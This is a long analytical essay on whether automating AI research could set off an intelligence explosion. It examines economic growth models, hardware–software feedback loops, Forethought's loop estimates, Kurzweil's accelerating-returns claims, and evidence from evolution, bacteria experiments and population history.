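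These figures are poor guides to AI research. The whole economy includes building work, nursing and transport, while AI research consists mostly of reading, writing code and running programs. AI research could therefore have few weak links long before the economy does. The huge increase in computing power is also a limited precedent, because computers automated particular tasks and left people to do most of the others. But any weak links that remain would still limit the speed of research. If people still have to choose which questions to investigate, a thousandfold improvement in coding won't make research a thousand times as fast.

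### Automation against the bottleneck

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The share can keep rising, so a bottleneck that holds back research one year may disappear the next. People can also move from automated tasks to those that machines cannot yet do.

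Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most that research could speed up if AI did its share of the tasks in unlimited quantities. The maximum, compared with people doing everything, is

1 / h^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ now measures how easily research tasks replace one another.

| Share that only people can do | Maximum speed-up if σ is 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ is 0.5 |
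|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

How fast the maximum rises depends on how fast the human share shrinks. If σ is 0.5 and the share halves every year, the maximum quadruples every year. If the share instead falls by a tenth each year, the maximum rises by about 23% a year, which could easily be too slow to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

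In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how research and automation in one field help research in others. They derive the exact condition under which these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, and find that automating research can help to meet it. This answers the weakest-link argument only if machines keep taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough, including those that have been hardest to automate.

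Tadepalli derives a similar condition for AI research alone, with fixed chips and a fixed human team. He starts by noting that the standard equation oddly implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert. In his model, no number of copies of an AI can do a task that is beyond its ability. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over new tasks quickly enough. It also requires AI to become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks it already does, because new abilities alone would spread the same chips over more tasks.

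Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must exceed 1. His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. His central estimate for new tasks is 3.45. It relies on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

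He then varied the inputs over the range of published estimates. AI took over new tasks fast enough in 85% of 200,000 simulations, but both requirements held in only 49%. He stresses that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result still suggests that the shrinking share of tasks left to humans is a less likely obstacle than the efficiency of AI, contrary to what one would expect from the weakest-link argument.

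This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. Choosing a promising research question may take an experienced scientist five minutes, but Tadepalli's method would count it as automated long before a routine programming job that takes a week. METR's tasks also have known answers or clear scores, so they may not test the kind of judgement that Charles Jones has in mind. Because Tadepalli leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, AI could meet both his requirements and still run short of chips.

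## Hardware and software improving each other

More and better chips would ease that shortage, and AI could help design and build them. This link between the two loops is the argument's fourth premise. If hardware progress speeds up software research and software progress speeds up hardware research, the two could accelerate together even if neither would alone.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues turn this premise into a quantitative condition. They model the economy as a network of fields, such as software research, hardware research and the production of goods, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, an effect economists call a spillover. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising.

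### Two fields

The simplest version has only software (S) and hardware (H), each with a fixed team of researchers:

dS/dt = a · H^p · S^(1−β_S)

dH/dt = b · S^q · H^(1−β_H)

The constants a and b set the starting pace. The exponent p measures the spillover from hardware to software, and q measures the spillover in the other direction. At p = 0.5, doubling hardware quality makes software research 1.41 times as productive. Each field has its own difficulty exponent, β_S or β_H, so progress in either would slow if the other stopped improving.

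Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers is larger than the product of the difficulty exponents:

p · q > β_S · β_H

With difficulty exponents of 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, the right-hand side is 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 each are therefore enough, since their product is 0.25, but spillovers of 0.4 each, with a product of 0.16, are not.

Suppose hardware doubles. At p = 0.5, this adds half a doubling to the effective effort in software research, which eventually produces half a doubling of software. At q = 0.5, the better software then adds a quarter of a doubling to the effort in hardware research. Hardware is easier to improve than software, and at a β_H of 0.2 each doubling of effort produces five doublings of hardware, so a quarter of a doubling produces 1.25. The next cycle therefore starts from a larger gain than the first. With both spillovers at 0.4, the first cycle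 produces only 0.8 of a doubling, and the gains shrink with each cycle.

Because the two spillovers are multiplied together, a strong effect in one direction can't make up for having none in the other. Better chips have helped software research for decades. But if software barely helped hardware research in return, with q at 0.05, p would have to exceed 4, meaning each doubling of hardware would have to make software research more than 16 times as productive.

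### The full condition

Automation can provide the missing spillover. AI labour is still computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, but computation now depends on the number and quality of the chips the economy has bought. If AI does 20% of hardware research, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to hardware research effort, whether the extra labour comes from better software or better chips.

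Write f_S and f_H for the shares of software and hardware research that AI does. These shares are now the spillovers. AI labour also helps each field with its own improvement, which offsets part of the rising difficulty, so the two-field condition becomes

f_S · f_H > (β_S − f_S) · (β_H − f_H)

as long as neither field can accelerate alone. Multiplying out and rearranging gives a simple sum:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

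Davidson and colleagues add the production of goods and services (Y) and research in the rest of the economy (A):

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α) · β_A) > 1

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other capital, and 1−α is labour's share. Each term gives the further percentage increase in AI labour that a 1% increase eventually produces through one route.

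| Term | How extra AI labour leads to more AI labour | Weight of each percentage point of automation |
|---|---|---|
| f_S/β_S | better software runs more AI workers on the same chips | 1 |
| f_H/β_H | research produces better chips | 5 |
| f_Y | higher output pays for more chips | 1 |
| f_A/((1−α) · β_A) | research raises productivity elsewhere, and the extra output pays for more chips | about 0.5 |

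The weights use the paper's difficulty exponents, which are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of the economy. The higher exponent for the rest of the economy means that research there runs into diminishing returns much faster than research on chips.

Dividing by 1−α accounts for reinvestment in ordinary machines. If α is 0.4, a 1% gain in productivity raises output by 1% at first. Part of the extra output buys machines, which raise output by a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. The production term includes the same reinvestment, but it cancels out because labour contributes only a share 1−α of output to begin with.

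If the terms add up to more than 1, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one. Below that point, the feedback still amplifies gains. At a sum of 0.5, an initial gain of 1% leads to further gains of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. At a sum of 0.9, the total is 10%. The last few percentage points of automation before the threshold therefore have much larger effects than the first few. Davidson and colleagues report in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of all tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating 13% would make growth explosive.

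### How much automation is enough

The weights in the table add up to about 7.5, and dividing 1 by 7.5 gives the 13%. Labour's share of income hardly affects this result, since any share between 50% and 75% gives the same rounded figure. The difficulty exponent for hardware matters far more. It comes from decades of research spending and transistor counts, and it could be higher in future, so the table below also shows the result if chips become as hard to improve as software.

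| Fields in which AI does the same share of tasks | Share needed if β_H is 0.2 | Share needed if β_H is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, including production | 13% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |

Public discussion of an intelligence explosion mostly concerns software, but in this model automating a fifth of hardware research does as much as automating all of software research. (The column gives hardware research about ten times the weight of production. These exponents give five times.)

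The value of 0.2 is probably too favorable to hardware, because past spending on chip research paid for equipment as well as people, and AI researchers do not supply equipment. If thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, returns to research fall from 5 to 3. AI would then have to do 25% of software and hardware research instead of 17%, or a third of hardware research alone.

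Even with lower returns, hardware could make up for a weak software loop. Suppose that AI does all software research, but that returns there are only 0.7, so software progress alone would slow down on a fixed stock of chips. The sum is then 0.3 short of 1. If returns to hardware research are 5, AI closes the gap by doing 6% of that research. It must do 10% if returns are 3, and 30% if they are 1. Showing that software progress would slow down on its own therefore rules out a software-only explosion, but may not rule out a slower one that includes chips.

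### What counts as automation

It is hard to know how close any field is to thirteen percent automation, which sounds like a low threshold. Davidson and colleagues describe the automated share as observable, along with labour's share of income and the returns to research. But outsiders can currently see very little of the automated share, and Chan and colleagues make visibility into the automation of AI research their first priority.

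Even a company with full access to its own records would have to decide what to count. Suppose chip engineers spend 20% of their time writing test scripts, and AI takes over all the writing. If the engineers now spend half of that time checking the scripts, AI has automated only about 10% of their work. Counting all the time they used to spend writing scripts would put hardware research at the threshold for explosive growth, while subtracting the checking time would put it at half the threshold. Counting scripts would be even worse, because it would show the task as fully automated whether or not engineers had to check the scripts.

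The low thresholds also depend on an assumption about bottlenecks. The main condition sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at exactly 1, which means extra AI labour can raise research productivity without limit. If AI does 20% of hardware research under this assumption, a millionfold increase in AI labour makes the research about 16 times as productive, even though people still do the other 80% at their old speed. With σ at 0.5, no amount of AI labour could make it more than 1.6 times as productive.

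Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which they call endogenous dampening, and reply, as before, that AI could take over the remaining tasks fast enough to offset it. The acceleration would therefore last only if AI quickly moved well beyond the 13%.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other field, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

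In the condition for acceleration, software contributes 1.00 to the sum, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software alone exactly meets the threshold of 1, so even a little automation elsewhere is enough to exceed it. Hardware research supplies about three-quarters of the excess.

With full automation and a β_S of 1, software on a fixed stock of chips would improve at a constant percentage rate. That rate is proportional to computing power, so if software doubles every six months on today's chips, it would double every three months on twice the computing power and about every 11 days on 16 times as much.

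The column reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued, computing power would reach 16 times its starting level in 28 months. Software growth would therefore accelerate even if people designed and built all the chips. It would eventually outpace any exponential, though it would never become infinite. In the simulation, the 5% automation elsewhere makes the supply of chips respond to AI progress too, so hardware and software improve each other.

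The result is sensitive to the inputs. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the same amount of automation would give a sum of 0.99, and growth would not explode. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't determine when growth becomes fast. They write that an economy only slightly above it might take many decades before its growth becomes explosive. Suppose AI labour takes two years to double the first time. If each doubling then takes 30% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about seven years. If each takes 10% less time, they need 20 years, and if each takes 1% less, they need 200. In that last case, a century passes before AI labour doubles in one year instead of two. By then it would be more than 10²⁰ times its starting level, so physical limits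 could easily end the growth before anyone noticed much acceleration.

In the model, progress is continuous, but chips arrive in generations. If each round of chip development takes two years, only three rounds fit into six years. A minimum time per round rules out a true singularity, so the six-year figure is better read as a rough estimate of when growth becomes extremely fast, and it is probably too early.

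All the exponents come from periods of ordinary growth, and they might not hold if research effort grew a thousandfold in a year. Cunningham and colleagues write that researchers still need to measure returns outside steady growth and to estimate the explosion condition with economic feedback included. They also suggest treating data as a separate research sector, alongside software and hardware.

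The limit Trammell describes on how many researchers can usefully work at once is one reason the exponents might change. It could matter sooner in hardware than in software, because chip researchers have to wait for physical tests, and building a simulator accurate enough to replace those tests would take research too. If so, the weight of 5 for hardware research would overstate what a sudden, large increase in AI researchers could achieve.

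The sum is also in some tension with the simulation's low rate of automation outside software. If AI can do every task in software research, including choosing the research questions, it can probably do more than 5% of the tasks in chip design, much of which is also done on a computer. A higher share would strengthen the result. If AI could do 10% of the tasks outside software, the sum would be 1.65.

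### Three loops and their odds

Designing better chips takes different work from producing more of them, so Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) splits the hardware loop in two. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes lithography machines). In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories.

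Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI does all the work in it, assuming there is no regulation, conflict or other human obstacle.

| Loop | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | about 3 months to train a model | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | many months to adapt factories and make chips | 10⁶ times |
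| Chip production | 80% | 90% | years to build factories | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill derive the chances by first asking whether the returns to research, r, are above 1. For software, they use the estimates described earlier, which are centred slightly above 1 and have wide ranges, so the chance that r is above 1 is close to 50%.

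Their estimate for chip technology starts from historical returns of about 5, measured as computation per dollar. They reduce this to 3 because thinking is only part of the input, then double it to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. They lower it to 4 because the easy improvements have already been made, then lower it again by an unstated amount because experts believe that current types of chip are close to their limits.

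The loop would slow down only if the value near 4 were badly wrong, yet they give a slowdown a 35% chance. This caution seems reasonable, since two of the adjustments are guesses of a factor of about two and chips could reach the limits of silicon suddenly. But the 65% therefore reflects judgement much more than data.

Their argument for chip production relies on copying. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of exactly 1 without any new ideas, and even slight improvements in robot design raise it above 1. The full condition is also met if AI and robots do all the work of production, because f_Y is then 1 and any automated research takes the sum over the threshold.

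The historical feedback loop between population and ideas offers some support. By their figures, the human population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. A robot version of the loop could weaken if raw materials became harder and harder to extract. In the past, better technology more than made up for such shortages, but demand for materials never doubled within months.

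Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of r, and the full condition reduces to this sum when AI performs every task. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each would therefore accelerate together, although each would slow down alone. This makes the combined chances of acceleration higher than the separate ones. Forethought estimates them at 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate alone would already be 82% for the first two and 96% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. All three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to be of little use in research, and both chip loops would be weaker if more computation stopped producing greater intelligence.

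These estimates provide little independent support for the economic model. Tom Davidson worked on both, and the 2025 estimates draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also helped develop the model. The two also measure different things, since the model gives how much automation would be enough if the exponents are right, while the estimates give the chance that complete automation would be enough at all.

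### Why the most reliable loop starts last

The feedback loop of building more factories is the most likely to accelerate but also the slowest to begin, largely because it works by copying physical plants. This requires no discoveries, so the returns are dependable, but digging foundations, installing machines and connecting power take time. A new algorithm can spread to every chip a developer owns within days, but there may not be another one to find.

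AI will probably also take over the work in this order. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect data on their own staff's work. Companies that want rapid progress also have the strongest incentive to automate the work that brings results soonest. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices at companies that do not develop AI. Researchers also often need physical experiments to test their ideas. Chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than most of AI.

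The short loops are unlikely to improve AI much without the long ones. Ord points out that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffolding, but that each covers a small part of what makes AI better at research. He expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffolding stays the same. On a larger scale, software could also run out of improvements if the stock of chips stays fixed.

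Forethought describes three ways in which the loops might follow one another:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate. Progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until AI and robots can also expand chip production, then slowly speeds up until AI's effective computing power doubles within months or less.
- **Bumpy:** Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. The chip loops take over later, after a long wait for new factories.
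- **Rapid:** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in chipmaking, so the chip loops start fast, before software has noticeably slowed.

The loops strengthen each other in all three scenarios, but only the rapid scenario fits the argument's conclusion without a long interruption. In the gradual scenario, the explosion comes after years of industrial growth, which would give governments and companies much more warning.

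The slower scenarios also involve more people who could stop or redirect the process. A software explosion could happen inside one company, but the chip technology loop depends on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and expanding production would involve mining, construction and energy companies in many more countries. Forethought thinks this would favour places that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. The economic model has no borders or rival firms, so it leaves out export controls, refusals to share designs and disputes over who gets the new chips.

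Whether the scenario is bumpy or rapid depends on whether better software can shorten the chip delays before its own gains run out. A thousandfold software gain is about ten doublings, which might take a few months in a strong software loop. Factories can't be built that quickly by present methods, so AI would at first have to get more out of existing ones. It could do this with new chip designs that need no new equipment, though each would still take months to manufacture. Robots could speed up construction later, but only if there were enough of them, and building them also requires factories.

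Forethought sees no physical reason why production must remain slow. Fruit flies, whose brains are a kind of computer, can double their numbers in days. Recent progress has doubled effective training computation about every three months, and Forethought considers a doubling every day conceivable. But unlike a computer chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and machines that copy general-purpose chips might take much longer to reproduce.

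## The comparison with biological evolution

Supporters of the argument have looked for precedents in the history of life, the longest record of designs improving repeatedly. Kurzweil holds that all evolutionary processes speed up. Yudkowsky draws a narrower lesson from the brains of human ancestors. Others point to the human population, whose growth accelerated for centuries. Any one of these claims could be right even if the others are wrong.

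### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out a law he named in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, so its growth rate increases. He regards both life and technology as evolutionary processes, and technology as a continuation of biology.

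*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* gives examples from biology and computing. DNA provided a protected record of designs from which further experiments could start. Basic animal body plans took shape in the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new forms about 540 million years ago, and organs such as the brain could then evolve quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and used computers to design later ones.

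Kurzweil accepts that progress with any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, but by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios. He sees long-run growth as a series of such curves. This answers the objection that exponential growth always ends, provided that a new method is ready each time an old one levels off.

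An appendix to one of his later books, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the law into equations. If computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, growth is exponential. Kurzweil gets faster growth by adding resources that grow exponentially, but this version simply assumes the growth in resources. Another version needs no outside help:

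dW/dt = W + W · ln W

The second term represents a network effect. Kurzweil reasons that when the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that each user's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of users.

Starting from 1, W reaches 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and about 194 million after three. Ordinary exponential growth with the same starting rate would give 2.7, 7.4 and 20. (The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t), which is correct only without the first term. Moravec gives the right one, exp(e^t − 1).)

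Kurzweil prefers growth that never becomes infinite because he doubts that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to reject an infinity, but it gives only weak support to his equation, in which W passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after little more than five units of time.

The equation also has no term for rising difficulty. If the difficulty exponent (β) is even slightly above zero, the growth term becomes W^(1−β) · ln W, and growth eventually becomes slower than exponential. Ord thinks the logarithmic form is plausible if researchers benefit a little from one another's work, but he notes that duplicated effort or rising difficulty could easily rule it out.

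Kurzweil also justifies the equation by its fit to the data. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. The appendix extends this curve to about 2023, when $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. The same formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025.

Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale that year for $999. It performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and the curve predicts nearly 900 times as many. At the very low precision that some AI programs can use, Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10¹⁵ a second, still 28 times fewer than predicted. Adjusting for inflation would narrow these gaps by less than a factor of two. Starting from the curve's value for 2005, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, or every 16 months at low precision, while the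 curve has it doubling every year. Computing power per dollar kept growing very quickly, but its growth rate did not keep rising.

### Milestones on logarithmic axes

For evolution as a whole, Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The gap between milestones is two billion years from the origin of life to the first complex cells, and 14 years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web.

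At both ends of the line, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half the time remaining until the present. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and complex cells appeared about halfway between then and now. The personal computer was about 28 years old when the book came out, and the Web arrived halfway through that period. If every gap were half the remaining time, infinitely many milestones would fit in before the present, like the shrinking rounds in the four-year series. Taken literally, the line therefore implies an infinity in about 2005, while Kurzweil's preferred equation has no such date.

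A simpler explanation is that people who compile such lists know and care more about recent events. The biologist P. Z. Myers argued in 2009 that the choice of events creates the curve. Kurzweil's biological milestones, for example, include mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it, so it must be younger, and the time between groups tends to shrink as the list narrows to one living species.

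The ancestry of the house mouse shows a similar pattern. Very roughly, rodents appeared 60 million years ago, the mouse family 25 million, the mouse genus 7 million and the house mouse half a million. The gaps shrink from 35 million years to 18 million and then 6.5 million, but this does not mean that mouse evolution is approaching infinite speed.

Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his selection of events. He combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same trend with more scatter. One person's bias is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the compilers could all have favored recent and human events. The lists also may not be fully independent. Two are by the physicist Theodore Modis, who also grouped events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters. If he based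 his two lists on the other thirteen, they add no new evidence.

Modis himself rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He thinks the 28 milestones fit an S-curve, on which change was fastest around 1990 and later milestones are spaced further apart. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the older milestones cannot settle the disagreement.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in the online magazine Edge that his exponential graphs become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether anyone could imagine a calculating device from 1901 offering better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, since anyone can measure calculations per dollar, but it does not work for milestones, because there is no common unit for measuring whether the Cambrian explosion and the printing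 press were equally large steps.

### Bacteria in twelve flasks

A better test would be to choose the measure first and then watch evolution happen. The biologist Richard Lenski began such an experiment in February 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria descended from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply 100-fold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out.

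Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive and grow in the same flask as the ancestor. Relative fitness is the number of times the evolved bacteria double divided by the number of times the ancestor does. The populations have now passed 80,000 generations, about as many generations as separate people today from early *Homo erectus*.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a simple formula described average fitness over the first 50,000 generations:

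fitness = (1 + b · t)^a

Here t is the number of generations. Rounded values of 0.1 for a and 0.005 for b give these results:

| Generation | Relative fitness | Average gain per 1,000 generations since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 2,000 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 0.026 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 2.34 | 0.0006 |

The gains shrink, but the formula has no ceiling. Wiser and his colleagues also tried a formula with a ceiling, which fitted less well. When they fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the one without a ceiling predicted the later generations much better.

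In the research equation, a team of fixed size would follow the same kind of curve, with β equal to 1/a, or about 10. Each doubling of fitness would then take about 1,000 times as long as the last. This slowdown looks far worse than the estimates for chips and software, but comparing the exponents directly would be misleading because fitness in a flask and computing efficiency are such different quantities.

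In the experiment, evolution built on its own products for tens of thousands of generations and still slowed down. This contradicts the broadest form of Kurzweil's law, in which order (how well information fits its purpose) increases exponentially in any evolutionary process. But Kurzweil stresses that natural evolution took place in a completely open system, where many levels evolved at once. The flasks keep the food supply and environment constant, so the experiment cannot test his claim that successful processes draw in more resources. It also measures growth on glucose, from which we can infer very little about intelligence.

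Two events in the flasks come closer to the feedback he describes. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate and then grew several times larger. Citrate had been in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present. This resembles the start of a new S-curve, but it happened in only one of the twelve populations.

In six populations, the mutation rate rose roughly a hundredfold, which gave selection many more variants to act on, but these populations became only modestly fitter than the others. Most mutations are useless or harmful, and good ones in different cells compete because the bacteria do not combine their genes through sex. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore produced little extra progress, much as a low duplication exponent (λ) would predict for a similar increase in researchers.

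### What human ancestry shows

Yudkowsky admits that his claim about human ancestry, that better brains did not become steeply harder to produce, is hard to quantify.

Fossils allow a rough check. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4.2 million years ago with a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* followed about 1.9 million years ago, averaging around 900, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, with around 1,350. Brain volume doubled in the first 2.3 million years and rose by half in the next 1.6 million. At that later rate, a doubling would take about 2.7 million years, only slightly longer than before.

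These figures support Yudkowsky's modest claim, but volume is a poor measure of intelligence. He points out that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work. He argues that evolution would have taken a much shorter path if quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to produce a human.

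The comparison could be powerful because natural selection did not become more skilful as brains improved. In the research equation, natural selection resembles a team of fixed size and ability. If such a team maintains constant percentage growth, β is close to zero. Once improvements also strengthen the team, growth accelerates at any λ above zero. At a λ of 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last.

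Yudkowsky adds that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could use its gains to do the equivalent of all three. He therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than human civilisation's.

However, unless selection for intelligence stayed equally strong, a steady pace doesn't show that improvements stayed easy to find. Selection may have grown stronger as our ancestors made more tools and competed in larger groups, in which case improvements could have become much harder to find while the pace stayed the same. It was similarly hard to separate effort from difficulty in the statistical studies of research.

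A larger brain may also have become easier to sustain. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Selection enlarges the brain only if the extra tissue helps survival and reproduction more than it hurts them. Yudkowsky thinks better wiring made extra tissue more useful. Meat and cooking could have produced the same growth by making energy easier to obtain, without any improvement in the brain's design.

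A selection effect also complicates the comparison with evolution. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how hard it was to become intelligent, so human ancestry would look successful even if almost every similar lineage had failed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012 and suggested looking at animals outside the human line of descent. Crows and octopuses evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from primates, which is some evidence that the early steps toward intelligence are not extremely rare. Neither developed science, so they provide little evidence about the later steps.

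### Where engineering differs from selection

Several differences between evolution and engineering favour the argument. A useful human gene needs many generations of about 25 years each to spread, while a developer can copy better software to every chip within days. Evolution also has no plan, and every intermediate animal has to survive and reproduce, so it cannot produce a complete redesign that would work well only when finished. Engineers can build and test parts separately and throw away a whole design.

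Brains also face constraints that computers avoid. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the mother has to supply the energy for its growth before birth and for some time afterwards. These constraints are a plausible reason why human brains have not grown noticeably for at least 100,000 years. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A single H100 chip uses 35 times as much power, and a data centre can hold many thousands of them. Computers have their own constraints, but a company can buy more electricity much faster than a species can evolve to support larger brains.

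Evolution also does not select specifically for intelligence. It favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, often resistance to disease or the ability to live on poor food. Engineers who aim directly at intelligence should make faster progress with the same effort.

But this difference also weakens Yudkowsky's evidence. If selection for intelligence had been weak before our ancestors, many easy improvements could still have been available to them. Four million years without a slowdown might then reflect only an early stage, when improvements were still easy to find. AI researchers have pursued intelligence deliberately for decades and may already have made many of the easy improvements.

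Selection had another advantage that AI research lacks. Every animal was a full-scale test in the real world, and nobody had to pay for it. An AI developer has to buy the computation for each experiment, and a small test may not predict what happens at full scale.

Culture complicates the comparison further. People owe much of their power to knowledge that earlier generations collected, and someone who grew up alone would be unlikely to invent even a bow. A modest improvement in brains may have had enormous effects because it let our ancestors start accumulating knowledge. Today's AI systems already learn from a large part of what people have written, so improving them by the same amount might not produce a comparable jump.

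Direct estimates for software should therefore carry more weight. The central estimate for computer vision implies that β is about 0.7 times λ, well above the near-zero value that human ancestry suggests. Evolution is better evidence about the ceiling than about β. A process with no foresight produced the human brain under tight limits on size and energy, so it would be surprising if nothing much better were possible.

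### A population that grew ever faster

The human population offers a real example of accelerating growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. With a very slight simplification, it is

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)

which becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better able to overcome obstacles to its own growth.

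In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave this reasoning a clearer mechanism, the loop between population and ideas described earlier. Since everyone can use the same idea, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. Ord notes that Kremer found the population's growth rate to be roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. In symbols, with N for population and k for a constant:

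dN/dt = k · N²

Each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate. The table starts with a growth rate of 0.5% at one billion people.

| World population | Year reached | Growth rate Kremer's rule predicts | Actual growth rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 1804 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 4% | 0.9% |

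Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the highest population density, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by size, as the theory predicts. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the crops and animals suitable for farming.

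Estimates of ancient populations are partly guesswork, and Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that they are too unreliable to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Hanson thinks growth sped up in jumps. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years with farming and every 15 years with industry.

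Another similar jump would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson's post gives a week to a month. Such growth would be explosive by ordinary standards, but it differs from the argument's conclusion because growth in Hanson's account is steady between jumps.

Yudkowsky objects that people who reason this way all choose different precedents and so reach different answers. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and Hanson chooses farming and industry. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can use so few cases to predict the next doubling time as precisely as Hanson does.

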